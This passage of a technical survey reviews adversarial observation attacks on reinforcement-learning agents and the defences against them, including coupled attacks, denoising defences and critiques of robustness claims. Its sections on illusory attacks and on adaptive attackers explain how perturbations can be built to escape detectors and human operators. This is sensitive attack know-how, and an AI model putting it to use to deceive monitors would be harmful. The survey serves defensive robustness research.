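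Liang and colleagues proved that the process reaches an approximate equilibrium if episodes have a fixed length, actions are discrete and every added policy is close to the best possible response. The process must end because each round before the last adds a new deterministic policy, and only finitely many exist. But that number is enormous for any sizeable task, and the robots in the experiments have continuous actions. The proof therefore supports the general approach without guaranteeing that a trained robot is robust.

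The method is also slow to train, taking about 20 hours on one graphics card for Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah, and about 40 hours for Ant and Humanoid.

### Rewards under coupled and uncoupled attacks

The first version of the paper compares GRAD with WocaR-RL and two forms of PA-ATLA. One form of PA-ATLA alternated training with an ordinary PA-AD attacker, and the other with a coupled one. Each was tested only against the kind of attack it had trained on. GRAD trained only against coupled attackers. Every agent used an LSTM, and the table shows the agent with median robustness out of ten training runs. "Plain" attacks are limited only by the usual budget.

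| Task | PA-ATLA: plain | PA-ATLA, coupled training: coupled | WocaR-RL: plain / coupled | GRAD: plain / coupled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,532 | 2,286 | 2,570 / 2,298 | 2,899 / 2,867 |
| Walker2d | 2,241 | 2,095 | 2,715 / 2,562 | 3,108 / 2,945 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,849 | 3,572 | 4,225 / 4,136 | 4,447 / 4,526 |
| Ant | 2,874 | 2,594 | 3,145 / 3,046 | 3,397 / 3,519 |

GRAD had the highest reward under both kinds of attack on all four robots. Its largest lead was on Humanoid, where it scored 2,864 under coupled attacks at a budget of 0.1, compared with 1,974 for WocaR-RL and 1,462 for PA-ATLA.

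The PA-ATLA agent with coupled training is the closest comparison to GRAD, because it trained against the same kind of attacker but without the populations. It did worse than WocaR-RL on every robot, so exposure to coupled attacks alone can't explain GRAD's success. The populations probably helped, but GRAD also trained for longer. It trained for 10 million steps on the three smaller robots and 20 million on the others, while the ATLA agents trained for 2 million or 10 million, depending on the task.

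The test attacks may also have been too weak. The results are the lowest rewards under six attacks according to the main text, but they come from PA-AD according to the appendix. On Hopper, the PA-ATLA agent scored 2,532 under attack, but an SA-RL attacker had reduced a PA-ATLA agent to 1,529 in the WocaR-RL experiments.

### How fewer options can lead to more damage

WocaR-RL trains without an attacker, so the same agents faced both kinds of attack. The coupled attacker did more damage to them on every robot, which seems impossible. Every coupled sequence of perturbations also satisfies the plain budget, so a plain attacker could have produced exactly the same sequence. Let $J(\pi,\nu)$ be the average return, $\mathcal N$ the set of all attackers within the plain budget, with or without memory, and $\mathcal N_{\bar\epsilon}$ the coupled ones among them. Then

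$$\min_{\nu \in \mathcal N_{\bar\epsilon}} J(\pi,\nu)\ \ge\ \min_{\nu \in \mathcal N} J(\pi,\nu).$$

The inequality applies to the best possible attackers, but the table shows the best attackers that training found. The plain attackers must therefore have fallen short of the optimum against WocaR-RL by at least 272 points on Hopper, 153 on Walker2d, 89 on HalfCheetah and 99 on Ant. The standard errors are 10 to 28 points, so chance variation between test episodes can't explain most of these gaps.

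Liang and colleagues suggest that the constraint makes the search easier by leaving fewer perturbations to try at each step. It also steers the search towards steady errors in one direction, which may upset a robot's balance more than errors that alternate between left and right. When they trained attackers with different values of $\bar\epsilon$ against a WocaR-RL agent, the damage peaked at 0.02 and fell as they loosened the constraint. A perfect attacker would never do less damage with more options, so the damage must have fallen because the search failed to find the best attacks.

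A coupled attack is thus useful for testing robustness under the plain budget. The reward of 2,298 on Hopper is an upper bound on WocaR-RL's worst-case reward against both kinds of attacker, so the plain result of 2,570 was too optimistic. If we take each agent's lower reward from the two kinds of attack, GRAD leads WocaR-RL by 25 percent on Hopper, 15 percent on Walker2d, 8 percent on HalfCheetah and 12 percent on Ant. Under the plain attacks alone, these leads would be between 5 and 14 percent.

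Liang and colleagues also argue that earlier defences are too conservative for coupled attacks and can fail against them. An agent that prepares for sudden swings may give up reward it could have kept against slower ones. But its true worst-case reward under the plain budget is also a lower bound on its reward against coupled attackers. If a coupled attacker pushes the reward below a published "worst case", that figure was higher than the true worst case.

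They also tried a stricter version that required each perturbation to stay close to the average of the previous ten. Over long stretches, this slows the attacker's drift to less than a fifth of its former speed. WocaR-RL's rewards hardly changed, at 2,256 on Hopper and 4,228 on HalfCheetah, and GRAD still did best on all five robots.

*TCRL* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) applies coupled attacks to agents that must keep a separate safety cost low while they earn reward. It uses a worst-case critic like WocaR-RL's, but for the cost instead of the reward. (One printed formula takes the lowest cost where the method needs the highest.) On two simple simulated tasks, its agent had an average cost of 3.8 under a coupled attack, compared with 75.4 for an undefended agent and 25.3 for one trained alternately with an attacker. Rewards varied too much to rank the methods. The published definition of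 the inducible actions doesn't involve the previous perturbation, so the critic seems to account for any attack within the plain budget, which includes coupled attacks by the inequality above.

### Why an agent's memory gives the attacker a use for memory

An attacker gains nothing from memory if the agent has none, but the proof assumes the agent's policy is stationary. An LSTM agent violates that assumption because it can take different actions after the same observation, depending on what came before.

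In a simple example, a car drives steadily along a motorway while an attacker controls its lane reading, which can be "left" or "right". The car compares each reading with the previous one and brakes if they differ. The true state never changes, so a deterministic attacker without memory always shows the same reading, and the car never brakes. If the attacker tosses a coin at each step, the car brakes half the time. An attacker that remembers its last reading can alternate between the two and make the car brake at every step.

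The reduction that Zhang and colleagues used to train SA-RL still works if the state of the attacker's decision process includes the agent's memory, $m_t$. The state is then $(s_t, m_t)$, and the optimal attacker is a function $\nu(s_t, m_t)$ instead of $\nu(s_t)$. The attacker doesn't need to read the memory if it can work out the contents from the observations it has shown the agent and the actions the agent has taken. In practice, a recurrent attacker has to learn to do this.

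Memory complicates the comparison between plain and coupled attacks. A coupled attack always depends on the previous perturbation, so it has a little memory by design. A plain attacker without memory would have been at a real disadvantage against the LSTM agents in the GRAD tests, but Liang and colleagues gave attackers the same recurrent networks as the agents, so the plain attackers could have learned to use memory too.

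Memory could also help an agent detect an attack. In *Illusory Attacks* (Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues, 2022), the agent checks its whole history for signs of an attack, so the attacker's policy must also depend on that whole history. The number of possible histories grows without limit as episodes get longer, so finding the agent's best policy is intractable in general, even if the agent knows the attacker's strategy.

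### Illusory attacks

A coupled perturbation changes slowly, but the resulting observations can still break the laws of physics. A robot's reported joint angles, for example, may not match its reported speeds. An operator who notices such errors can stop the system or switch to a backup. Franzmeyer and colleagues therefore limited how detectable an attack may be. Let $\rho_0$ be the distribution of the agent's observations and actions over a normal episode, and $\rho_\nu$ the same distribution under attack. The attacker solves

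$$\min_\nu\ \mathbb{E}_\nu[R] \quad \text{subject to} \quad D_{KL}(\rho_0 \,\|\, \rho_\nu) \le d,$$

where $R$ is the agent's return and $d$ is a detectability threshold. (The paper calls it $\epsilon$.) If the divergence is zero, the two distributions are identical, and no test based on the agent's observations and actions can do better than guessing. An attack that achieves this is a perfect illusory attack.

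A one-step game from the paper shows how much damage an attacker gives up to stay hidden. The game starts in state A with probability 1/3 and in state B with probability 2/3, and each state calls for a different action. Suppose the right action earns 2 in A and 0.5 in B, and a wrong action earns nothing. These values reproduce the returns in the paper. Without an attack, the agent earns 1 on average. An ordinary attacker always shows the wrong state and reduces the average to 0, but the agent then sees A in two thirds of games instead of one third. After about 20 games, the observations would typically be 100 times as likely under the attack as under normal play.

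The attacker stays hidden by showing B whenever the true state is A, and showing A in half of the games that start in B. The agent still sees A in a third of all games, so nothing looks unusual. The agent acts correctly only when the attacker truthfully shows B, which happens in a third of games, so its average return is 1/6.

For longer tasks, Franzmeyer and colleagues built perfect illusory attacks in which the attacker replaces the first observation with its mirror image, which is just as likely because the starting states are distributed symmetrically. The attacker then simulates the episode from this false start, using the agent's actions, and shows the agent the simulated states. The agent controls the simulated robot correctly, while the real robot receives actions meant for a different state. This requires an accurate simulator and a perturbation large enough to cover any difference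 between the real and simulated states.

They also trained attackers with a limited budget, penalising each false observation for its distance from what the simulator predicted. If the average violation exceeded the threshold, the penalty's weight rose. The table compares both types with SA-RL on undefended PPO agents, giving the agent's reward and the share of episodes that an automatic detector flagged. The budget for SA-RL and the learned illusory attacks was 0.2 in Euclidean distance, so it is not comparable with the $\ell_\infty$ budgets used elsewhere.

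| Task | No attack | SA-RL | Learned illusory | Perfect illusory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −189 / 3.2% | −1,387 / 100% | −980 / 3.6% | −1,205 / 3.0% |
| CartPole | 500 / 3.2% | 9 / 100% | 11 / 3.7% | 30 / 3.1% |
| HalfCheetah | 2,595 / 3.1% | −1,644 / 100% | −241 / 0% | 6 / 2.9% |
| Hopper | 958 / 2.8% | −762 / 95.6% | −261 / 1.6% | 679 / 3.1% |

The detector flagged almost every SA-RL episode but did not flag illusory attacks noticeably more often than normal play. The learned illusory attacks did less damage than SA-RL but still made all four agents fail. The perfect attack on Hopper reduced the agent's reward by only 29 percent, perhaps because a mirrored starting position is still close to the true one.

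On HalfCheetah, the detector flagged none of the episodes with learned illusory attacks, although it raised false alarms in about 3 percent of normal ones. The attacked sequences may have looked too regular, which a different detector could exploit. The theory also assumes that the agent doesn't monitor its reward while in use. A robot that can measure its progress independently could notice that it isn't moving as expected.

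People had similar trouble detecting illusory attacks. Franzmeyer and colleagues showed ten students short videos of Pendulum and CartPole. The students called 81 percent of the SA-RL videos suspicious, compared with 32 percent of the illusory ones and 34 percent of the normal ones. Ten people are too few to prove that illusory attacks are as inconspicuous as normal play, but the difference from SA-RL is large.

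### Changing what an image shows

Xiaolin Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) say in *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* that illusory attacks of this kind are hard to apply to images. (Yanchao Sun, who led the work on PA-AD, is a different researcher.) They also argue that recent defences for image-based agents look strong mainly because norm-bounded attacks hardly change what an image shows. In a driving simulator, PGD with a budget of 15/255 covered the picture with visible noise but left the pedestrians where they were, so a defence that removes the noise can recover the relevant information.

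The SHIFT attack has no norm limit. It uses a diffusion model, a network that generates an image by starting with pure noise and removing the noise step by step. The attacker trains the model on normal play to generate frames that could plausibly follow the preceding ones. During the attack, the agent's action values steer it towards frames that lead the agent to take a harmful action in the true state, and a second network, trained to recognise unrealistic frames, keeps the generated frames believable.

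Sun and colleagues define these aims by comparing a false frame with the frames that the environment can produce. The false frame is realistic if it is close to one of them, and it changes the meaning if the closest one is not the true frame. It fits the history if the closest real frame had a nonzero probability of following what the agent saw. This last condition is weaker than the one for illusory attacks. If a pedestrian steps out of view every time the car reaches a crossing, each frame may be possible, but a detector could notice the pattern over many crossings.

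SHIFT has two versions. Suppose a car approaches a crossing with a pedestrian on it. SHIFT-O bases each false frame on the true history and removes the pedestrian while leaving most of the scene intact. SHIFT-I continues from the false frames it has already shown, so the car appears to have passed the crossing when the crossing is still ahead. SHIFT-I strays further from the true scene, so it is easier to detect if the agent has another source of information about its location.

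SHIFT broke every defence that Sun and colleagues tested, including those that use denoising, and cut the reward by more than half in various environments. On several standard measures, its frames also looked more natural than those of earlier attacks. However, the attacker knew the agent's policy and defences, saw the true state in real time and could replace the whole image. SHIFT may still fall short of the worst case, because it relies on the same kind of action values as Robust Sarsa, which doesn't plan ahead.

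These results show a limit of the smoothness penalty and of certificates for small budgets. Such defences correct a network that misreads an image whose content has barely changed. In a SHIFT-O frame, the crossing is empty, so driving on is the right response to the image, and a smoother network would also drive on. An agent with memory might recall the pedestrian from frames it saw before the attack began. Against SHIFT-I, the recent frames in memory are also false, so the agent may need a second sensor that the attacker can't reach.

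## Inferring the true state before acting

A false observation still contains information about the true state. If a position reading of 5.0 can be wrong by at most 0.5, the true position lies between 4.5 and 5.5, and earlier readings may narrow the range further. *Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning Against Adversarial State Perturbations* (Sun and Zheng, 2024) bases a defence on this idea. The agent tracks the states it could be in and chooses the action with the best worst-case value across them. When the observations are images, a diffusion model cleans each frame first.

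Unlike SA-DQN and WocaR-RL agents, Sun and Zheng's agent acts on perturbed observations during training too, but it still learns values using the true state, which the simulator provides.

### Choosing the best worst case

If the reading $\hat s$ is within the budget of the true state $s$, then $s$ is also within the budget of $\hat s$. The candidates are therefore the states in $B(\hat s)$, and the agent follows the rule

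$$\pi(\hat s) = \arg\max_a \min_{s \in B(\hat s)} Q(s,a).$$

Sun and Zheng tested this on a 10 by 10 map with walls. The agent moves half a unit and loses 1 point per step. It earns 200 points for finding the gold and loses 50 for hitting the bomb. In an invented example on such a map, the agent reads its horizontal position as 5.0, the budget is 0.5, and possible positions are half a unit apart. Going straight up leads to the gold, unless the agent is really at 5.5, where the bomb is in the way.

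| True position | Value of going straight up | Value of a detour |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | 190 | 180 |
| 5.0 | 190 | 182 |
| 5.5 | −51 | 184 |
| Worst case | −51 | 180 |

An ordinary DQN agent treats the reading as correct and goes straight up. The pessimistic agent compares −51 with 180 and takes the detour, which scores 8 points less than going straight up if the reading is right and 235 more if the true position is 5.5.

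The rule can be more cautious than the threat requires. The reading may be off by $\epsilon$ in one direction while the worst candidate lies $\epsilon$ further on, so the agent may guard against a state $2\epsilon$ from the true one. Sun and Zheng proved a limit on what this costs compared with the best policy without an attacker:

$$\frac{1+\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\Delta, \qquad \Delta = 2\epsilon\gamma\left(l_r + l_p |S| \frac{R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\right).$$

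Here $l_r$ and $l_p$ limit how fast rewards and transition probabilities change from one state to the next, and $|S|$ is the number of states. At $\gamma = 0.99$ the first factor is 19,900, and $\Delta$ grows with the number of states, so the bound is too loose to be useful for any sizeable task. The learned values may also fail to converge. Sun and Zheng give two value tables that differ by at most 10 before an update and by 10.89 after it, because the update also changes which action the agent prefers.

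### Narrowing the set with history

The agent can rule out candidates that it could not have reached. Let $M_t$ be the set of possible true states at time $t$. After action $a_t$ and a new reading $\hat s_{t+1}$, the agent keeps only the states that satisfy both conditions:

$$M_{t+1} = \{s' : p(s' \mid s, a_t) > 0 \text{ for some } s \in M_t\} \cap B(\hat s_{t+1}).$$

In the example, suppose the previous reading was 4.0 and the agent then moved half a unit to the right. It was at 3.5, 4.0 or 4.5, so it must now be at 4.0, 4.5 or 5.0. The new reading of 5.0 allows 4.5, 5.0 or 5.5. Only 4.5 and 5.0 are in both sets, so the agent can safely go straight up.

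This set depends only on the rules of the environment and the attacker's budget, whereas a POMDP belief also depends on the attacker's strategy. The true state always remains in the set if the attacker stays within that budget. A larger perturbation can remove it, and the agent then treats the remaining wrong states as the only possibilities.

An attacker within the budget can still make the set less useful. Suppose the agent was really at 4.5 before its move. A reading of 4.0 lets it rule out 5.5 one step later. If the attacker shows 5.0 instead, the agent is left with 5.0 and 5.5 and takes the unnecessary detour. The loss is only 8 points, but an attacker who plans ahead might combine many such losses. According to Sun and Zheng, how to design an attacker that manipulates the belief is an open problem.

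Computing the exact set is infeasible when the state has many continuous coordinates. The practical version, BP-DQN, replaces $M_t$ with 30 weighted guesses about the hidden state, which a recurrent network updates after every action and reading. Sun and Zheng trained this network on 30 episodes in which both the agent and the attacker acted at random. The guarantee no longer holds, since all 30 guesses may be wrong, and a planning attacker may produce sequences unlike any in the training data.

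BP-DQN is also more pessimistic than the rule alone. Its training target is

$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} \min_{m \in M} Q(m,a'),$$

where $M$ should be the set for the next state. (The printed algorithm uses the set for the current one.) If the next state is position 5.0 in the example, the target uses 180, the detour's worst value, although the simulator knows that the detour is worth 182 from there. The version of the algorithm that stores values in a table uses 182.

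### Cleaning images with a diffusion model

Perturbing every pixel of a game screen usually produces a picture the game could never display. Pong's screen, for example, has a white bar with a uniform brightness of 236 out of 255. An attack with a budget of 15/255 spreads the bar's pixels between 221 and 251. Sun and Zheng's second algorithm, DP-DQN, uses a diffusion model trained on clean frames to undo such changes. The model starts from the perturbed frame instead of pure noise, so it needs only part of the usual denoising process. It generates four cleaned versions of each frame, and the agent applies the pessimistic rule to them.

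In training, the true frames also go through the diffusion model before they enter the replay buffer, so the Q network learns from the same kind of image it will later act on. DP-DQN doesn't use history, which Sun and Zheng argue matters less when a perturbation barely changes what the image shows.

DP-DQN has two versions. DP-DQN-O uses an ordinary diffusion model and takes 10 or 30 denoising steps per frame. DP-DQN-F uses a distilled model, which learns to do two steps in one. Repeating the distillation reduces the number of steps further, and DP-DQN-F needs between one and four.

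### Rewards at small and large budgets

Sun and Zheng attacked every agent with PGD, PA-AD, and Huang and colleagues' attack on the preferred action. The first table gives each agent's average reward over ten gridworld episodes under whichever of the three attacks lowered it most.

| Agent | No attack | $\epsilon = 0.1$ | $\epsilon = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 156.5 | −10.7 | −53 |
| SA-DQN | 20.8 | −97.5 | −100 |
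| WocaR-DQN | −63 | −100 | −63.2 |
| BP-DQN | 163 | 147 | 114 |

BP-DQN kept most of its reward even when every reading could be off by a full step. The comparison with SA-DQN and WocaR-DQN is less informative, because both agents did badly even without an attack. The attacks on BP-DQN may also have been weak. Under PA-AD with a budget of 0.1, it scored 172 points, slightly more than it did without an attack. A well-trained attacker would not raise the reward, because it could always leave the observations unchanged.

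Both parts of the method seem to matter on the gridworld. Under a PGD attack at 0.5, the full method earned 176. A plain DQN agent acting on a single predicted state earned 46, and the trained BP-DQN agent earned −71 when given random points from the box instead of its 30 predictions. That last agent was trained with the belief network, so its score doesn't show how well pessimism alone could work.

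On Atari, the advantage appears at the largest budget. The table again gives the lowest score under the three attacks.

| Game | Agent | No attack | 1/255 | 3/255 | 15/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | SA-DQN | 21 | 21 | 18.7 | −21 |
| Pong | WocaR-DQN | 21 | 21 | 19.7 | −21 |
| Pong | RADIAL | 21 | 21 | 21 | −21 |
| Pong | DP-DQN-O | 19.9 | 19.9 | 19.8 | 19.3 |
| Pong | DP-DQN-F | 20.8 | 18.6 | 20.0 | 18.2 |
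| Freeway | SA-DQN | 30 | 20.1 | 9.5 | 0 |
| Freeway | WocaR-DQN | 31.2 | 24.9 | 12.3 | 21.6 |
| Freeway | RADIAL | 33.4 | 33.4 | 32.8 | 21.6 |
| Freeway | DP-DQN-O | 28.8 | 28.6 | 28.3 | 28.6 |
| Freeway | DP-DQN-F | 31.2 | 30.0 | 30.1 | 28.9 |

At budgets of 1/255 and 3/255, RADIAL was better than both versions of DP-DQN. At 15/255, the defences other than DP-DQN collapsed on Pong. WocaR-DQN scored 21.6 on Freeway with an agent that always moved forward, whatever it saw. Wu and Vorobeychik's staged training had already withstood a budget of 25/255 on Pong without a diffusion model, but Sun and Zheng did not include it in their comparison.

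On Pong, the diffusion model accounted for nearly all of the full method's performance under attack. A plain DQN agent with the diffusion model in front of it scored 18.8 under PA-AD at 15/255, compared with 19.3 for the full method. Over ten episodes, that difference could easily be due to chance.

### The cost of thinking before each action

The diffusion model has to run before every decision. Sun and Zheng measured training and playing speed on a single graphics card:

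| Task | Method | Training, hours | Frames per second in play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gridworld | SA-DQN | 3 | 607 |
| Gridworld | WocaR-DQN | 3.5 | 721 |
| Gridworld | BP-DQN | 9.1 | 192 |
| Pong | SA-DQN | 38 | 502 |
| Pong | WocaR-DQN | 50 | 635 |
| Pong | DP-DQN-O | 49.5 | 6.6 |
| Pong | DP-DQN-F | 43 | 93 |

Sun and Zheng's methods take about as long to train on Pong as WocaR-DQN, even counting the time to train the belief or diffusion model and the ordinary DQN agent from which robust training starts. In play, however, DP-DQN-O needs about 150 milliseconds per frame, which is far too slow for real time because an Atari console shows 60 frames per second. DP-DQN-F is fast enough, at about 11 milliseconds, but still takes five times as long as SA-DQN. A car or robot that had to process larger images on a smaller computer would have less time to spare.

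### DMBP: denoising for agents that learn from recordings

In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns from a fixed set of recorded experience and never acts in the environment during training, so methods such as ATLA don't apply directly. *DMBP* (Yang and Xu, 2024) places a diffusion model between the sensors and a trained policy, which remains unchanged. The model estimates the current state from the noisy observation, the last action and its own earlier estimates. DMBP averages 50 parallel estimates because a single one could be far off by chance.

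Feeding estimates back into the model can cause errors to build up. If it places a robot's leg slightly too far forward at one step, the next estimate starts from that mistake. Yang and Xu therefore trained the model over several consecutive steps. Their loss is

$$L = \sum_{m=t}^{t+M-1} \left\| n_\theta(\hat s_m, a_{m-1}, \bar\tau_{m-1}) - n_m \right\|^2,$$

where $n_m$ is the noise added to the true state, $n_\theta$ is the network's estimate of it, and $\bar\tau_{m-1}$ contains the preceding states. At the first step those states are the true ones. Later, the network's own reconstructions replace them, as they will in use. On Hopper, training with $M=1$ led to severe error accumulation, while increasing $M$ beyond 6 brought little further benefit.

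Yang and Xu tested five offline algorithms with and without DMBP on a standard benchmark, where a random policy scores about 0 and an expert about 100. On Hopper, with recordings from an agent still in training, a MAD attack of size 0.10 cut the score of one algorithm, CQL, from 96.9 to 32.1. With DMBP it scored 88.9. Another, Diffusion QL, fell from 95.7 to 9.9 and recovered only to 38.3. (They applied the perturbations to unnormalised states, so the sizes aren't comparable with the earlier MuJoCo budgets.)

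DMBP did not always help. RORL, an offline algorithm that already smooths its policy, scored 79.8 on Hopper when trained on expert recordings and tested under an attack guided by action values. Adding DMBP lowered its score to 59.4. When a policy already tolerates a perturbation, the denoiser's errors can apparently do more harm than the perturbation itself. However, DMBP can fill in readings from sensors that have failed completely, which a smoothness penalty cannot do.

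### Detecting an attack before correcting it

DP-DQN and DMBP process every observation, even when there is no attack. In *Defending Observation Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Detection and Denoising*, Xiong, Eappen and colleagues (2022) had earlier used a separate detector to decide when to correct an observation. The detector is a recurrent autoencoder, a network that compresses a sequence of observations and reconstructs it. It trains only on normal play, so it should reconstruct perturbed sequences badly. If any coordinate of the latest observation differs from its reconstruction by more than a threshold, a second network, the denoiser, replaces the observation with its estimate of the true one. The policy remains frozen.

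Xiong and colleagues created the denoiser's training data by recording 10,000 to 20,000 normal episodes per robot and then perturbing the recordings. No robot has to act under attack during training, which would matter for a physical machine that could break in a fall. They trained the denoiser on MAD and a critic-based attack, and tested it on those two plus SA-RL and an attack that plans a harmful sequence of actions. The table gives PPO agents' natural reward and their lowest reward under the four attacks.

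| Task | Budget | No defence: attack | Detection and denoising: natural / attack | ATLA: natural / attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.075 | 217 | 3,201 / 2,615 | 3,220 / 1,761 |
| Walker2d | 0.1 | −38 | 3,980 / 1,393 | 3,819 / 1,430 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.15 | 274 | 7,634 / 3,765 | 6,294 / 4,617 |
| Ant | 0.15 | −351 | 5,538 / 1,042 | 5,313 / 3,765 |
| Humanoid | 0.15 | 396 | 4,429 / 1,695 | 4,108 / 2,719 |

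The defence greatly improved every agent's reward under attack, and each agent kept at least 95 percent of its natural reward. By Xiong and colleagues' count, the defence beat ATLA in five of ten comparisons. Four of those wins came from agents trained with TD3, a refinement of DDPG, whereas ATLA uses PPO. Among the PPO agents, only the Hopper agent did better than ATLA in the worst case.

### What a denoiser assumes about the attack

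A denoiser must be set to remove roughly the right amount, because removing too little leaves some of the attack and removing too much may erase real information. Sun and Zheng describe DP-DQN as independent of the budget, and they used the same agent, trained at 1/255, in all their Atari tests. But they adjusted the diffusion model to suit the test. DP-DQN-O took 10 denoising steps at the two smaller budgets and 30 at the largest. On Pong, DP-DQN-F had different settings for different attacks as well as budgets. A defender would not know which settings to choose.

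DMBP has the same problem. *Forecasting in Offline Reinforcement Learning for Non-stationary Environments* (2025) used it as a baseline and found that DMBP's number of diffusion steps has to be set by hand for each size and type of noise. The paper reports DMBP's best result from a range of values tried at test time.

These methods also need clean data. *ADG* (2025) introduced a way to repair corrupted recordings because DMBP could not handle errors in its training set. Sun and Zheng tested a milder version of the problem by training their agents in an environment already under attack, but giving the belief or diffusion model 30 clean episodes. BP-DQN's natural reward fell from 163 to 102, and its lowest reward at a budget of 0.5 fell from 114 to 13. On Freeway, DP-DQN-F's lowest score at a budget of 15/255 fell only from 28.9 to 23.6.

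### Attackers who know about the denoiser

An attacker who knows about the denoiser can look for a perturbation that is still harmful after denoising. In a gradient attack, this means differentiating through $\pi(\mathrm{den}(\hat s))$ instead of $\pi(\hat s)$. This attacker can also reuse the original attack, so adapting should never leave the agent with more reward.

Xiong and colleagues tested adaptive versions of all four attacks, which also targeted the detector. The largest loss was on Ant, where the TD3 agent's reward under MAD fell by a further 28 percent. But in 23 of the 40 combinations of robot, algorithm and attack, the reward rose, by as much as 63 percent on Hopper. These increases are a sign of poorly optimised attacks, not of a stronger defence. Xiong and colleagues attribute them to randomness in the detector and denoiser and to the difficulty of fooling the detector and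 the policy together. An attacker could reduce the effect of the randomness by averaging gradients over several random draws.

Their published formulas suggest a further reason. The detector raises an alarm when its reconstruction $\det(\hat s)$ is far from $\hat s$, so the attacker should keep that distance small. The formulas for three of the four attacks instead make $\|\det(\hat s) - s\|_\infty$ as large as possible. Since $s$ and $\hat s$ differ by at most $\epsilon$,

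$$\|\det(\hat s) - \hat s\|_\infty \ge \|\det(\hat s) - s\|_\infty - \epsilon,$$

and an attacker following the formulas would tend to set off the alarm. The main text describes the correct aim, so this may be a misprint. The adaptive SA-RL attacker didn't need the formula because it trained against the complete system. It changed the reward by between −16 and +17 percent.

Yang and Xu also let their attacker use the denoiser, but it tried only 20 random perturbations. It passed each through DMBP and kept the one that changed the action most or gave the lowest estimated value. Hopper's observation has 11 numbers. If the most harmful perturbation requires a particular sign for each, a random draw has a 1 in 2,048 chance of getting every sign right. A gradient search through DMBP would be a much harder test.

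Sun and Zheng report no attack that follows gradients through the diffusion model or the belief network. In training, their simulated attacker used PGD against the Q network as if the agent trusted its observation, so the agent never trained against an attacker that accounted for the purifier. They don't specify whether PA-AD's gradient step went through the purifier at test time. Sun and colleagues later found that the SHIFT attack, designed assuming full knowledge of the defences, reduced DP-DQN's score on Pong to −20.6 and that of an image-based version of DMBP to −14.0. But SHIFT has no norm limit, so these scores don't show how either defence would perform against an adaptive attacker restricted to 15/255.

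## Whether robustness claims survived stronger attacks

SHIFT broke DP-DQN without keeping to the perturbation budget, but stronger attacks within the budget also reduced the performance of several older defences. Some loss is expected, but a defence has failed if its agents do no better than undefended ones against the same attacks.

### SA-PPO and ATLA after 2020

In 2021, Zhang and colleagues attacked SA-PPO agents with Robust Sarsa (RS), the strongest attack of the year before, and then with SA-RL, a learned adversary. Compared with RS, SA-RL reduced the reward by about a quarter on Walker2d (from 3,808 to 2,908) and Ant (from 3,412 to 2,511), and by less than a tenth on HalfCheetah (from 3,283 to 3,028) and Hopper (from 1,130 to 1,076).

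PA-AD did far more damage. The table gives each agent's lowest reward under the attacks that predate SA-RL, then with SA-RL added, and then with PA-AD added as well. The PA-AD results for PPO and ATLA come from Sun and colleagues, and those for SA-PPO come from the WocaR-RL tests that Liang and colleagues published in 2022.

| Task | PPO | SA-PPO | ATLA with LSTM and penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 794 / 636 / 160 | 1,130 / 1,076 / 856 | 2,073 / 1,772 / 1,232 |
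| Walker2d | 1,336 / 1,086 / 804 | 3,668 / 2,908 / 1,042 | 3,239 / 3,239 / 1,224 |
| HalfCheetah | 489 / −660 / −660 | 3,283 / 3,028 / 2,512 | 4,806 / 4,806 / 2,576 |
| Ant | 268 / −872 / −2,580 | 3,412 / 2,511 / −1,296 | 4,136 / 3,765 / 220 |

Under stronger attacks, SA-PPO's lead over plain PPO shrank from 2,332 points to 238 on Walker2d. On Ant the lead fell from 3,144 to 1,284, and SA-PPO's own reward became negative. HalfCheetah was the exception, where SA-PPO still scored 2,512 points and its lead grew. The lead on Hopper doubled, but only because plain PPO's reward dropped to 160.

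In 2021, the ATLA training method beat SA-PPO by 1,778 points of reward under attack on HalfCheetah. Under PA-AD, a stronger attack, its lead shrank to 64 points. On Ant, PA-AD cut ATLA's reward under attack by 94 percent, but ATLA still scored 1,516 points more than SA-PPO. The PA-AD tests left out Humanoid, where SA-PPO had its best result in 2020.

WocaR-RL seemed to hold up better. In the 2023 tests of coupled attacks, its rewards were at most 6 percent below the 2022 figures. However, Liang was the first author of both papers, and no outside group had yet trained a large number of attackers against the method.

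### 2,328 attackers per agent

Andam and colleagues tested robustness claims against stronger attacks in September 2026. They objected that in earlier tests, researchers tried only about 30 to 200 attackers per agent and often didn't publish the settings. A learned attacker has its own learning rate and other settings, and a badly tuned attacker makes any agent look robust.

To find out whether attack settings that work well against one defence also work well against others, they trained six defences and attacked each with the same 432 configurations of PA-AD. For each defence they listed the most damaging 5 percent, about 22 configurations. They compared the lists using Jaccard similarity, which is the number of configurations on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Two lists of 22 with four in common would score 4/40, or 0.1. The similarities were low, so an attacker tuned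 on one defence is a poor test of another.

They therefore repeated the whole search for every defence, with 1,296 PA-AD attackers, 600 SA-RL attackers and 432 RS attackers. The published search grids contain 776 distinct settings, so the total of 2,328 attackers corresponds to three random seeds per setting. Every attack lasted 1,000 episodes, compared with 50 in 2021. Testing six methods on one robot took about 8,300 hours of single-core processor time.

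Andam and colleagues also drew random samples of 7, 14, 28 and 56 settings for RS attacks on PA-ATLA agents. No sample contained a stronger attack than the full grid did, but the larger samples came close, so a smaller search might be almost as effective.

### Averaging over the worst attackers

With so many attackers, the choice of summary matters. Andam and colleagues showed five agents under 432 PA-AD attacks. The mean and the median both favoured an agent that failed catastrophically against some attackers over one that never did. They recommend the minimum together with the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average return over the worst share $\alpha$ of attackers. If $R_{(1)} \le R_{(2)} \le \dots$ are the returns against $N$ attackers in ascending order, then

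$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha = \frac{1}{\alpha N}\sum_{i=1}^{\alpha N} R_{(i)}.$$

Suppose agent A earns 4,000 against 98 attackers and 200 against the other two, while agent B earns 3,000 against all 100. A has the higher mean, 3,924 to 3,000. At $\alpha = 0.02$, CVaR is 200 for A and 3,000 for B. At $\alpha = 0.1$, it is 3,240 for A, so A leads again. The choice of $\alpha$ thus reflects how much a rare failure matters to the user. A similar reversal occurred on Walker2d, where Advis beat SA-PPO against the strongest 2 percent of attackers but lost to it over larger shares.

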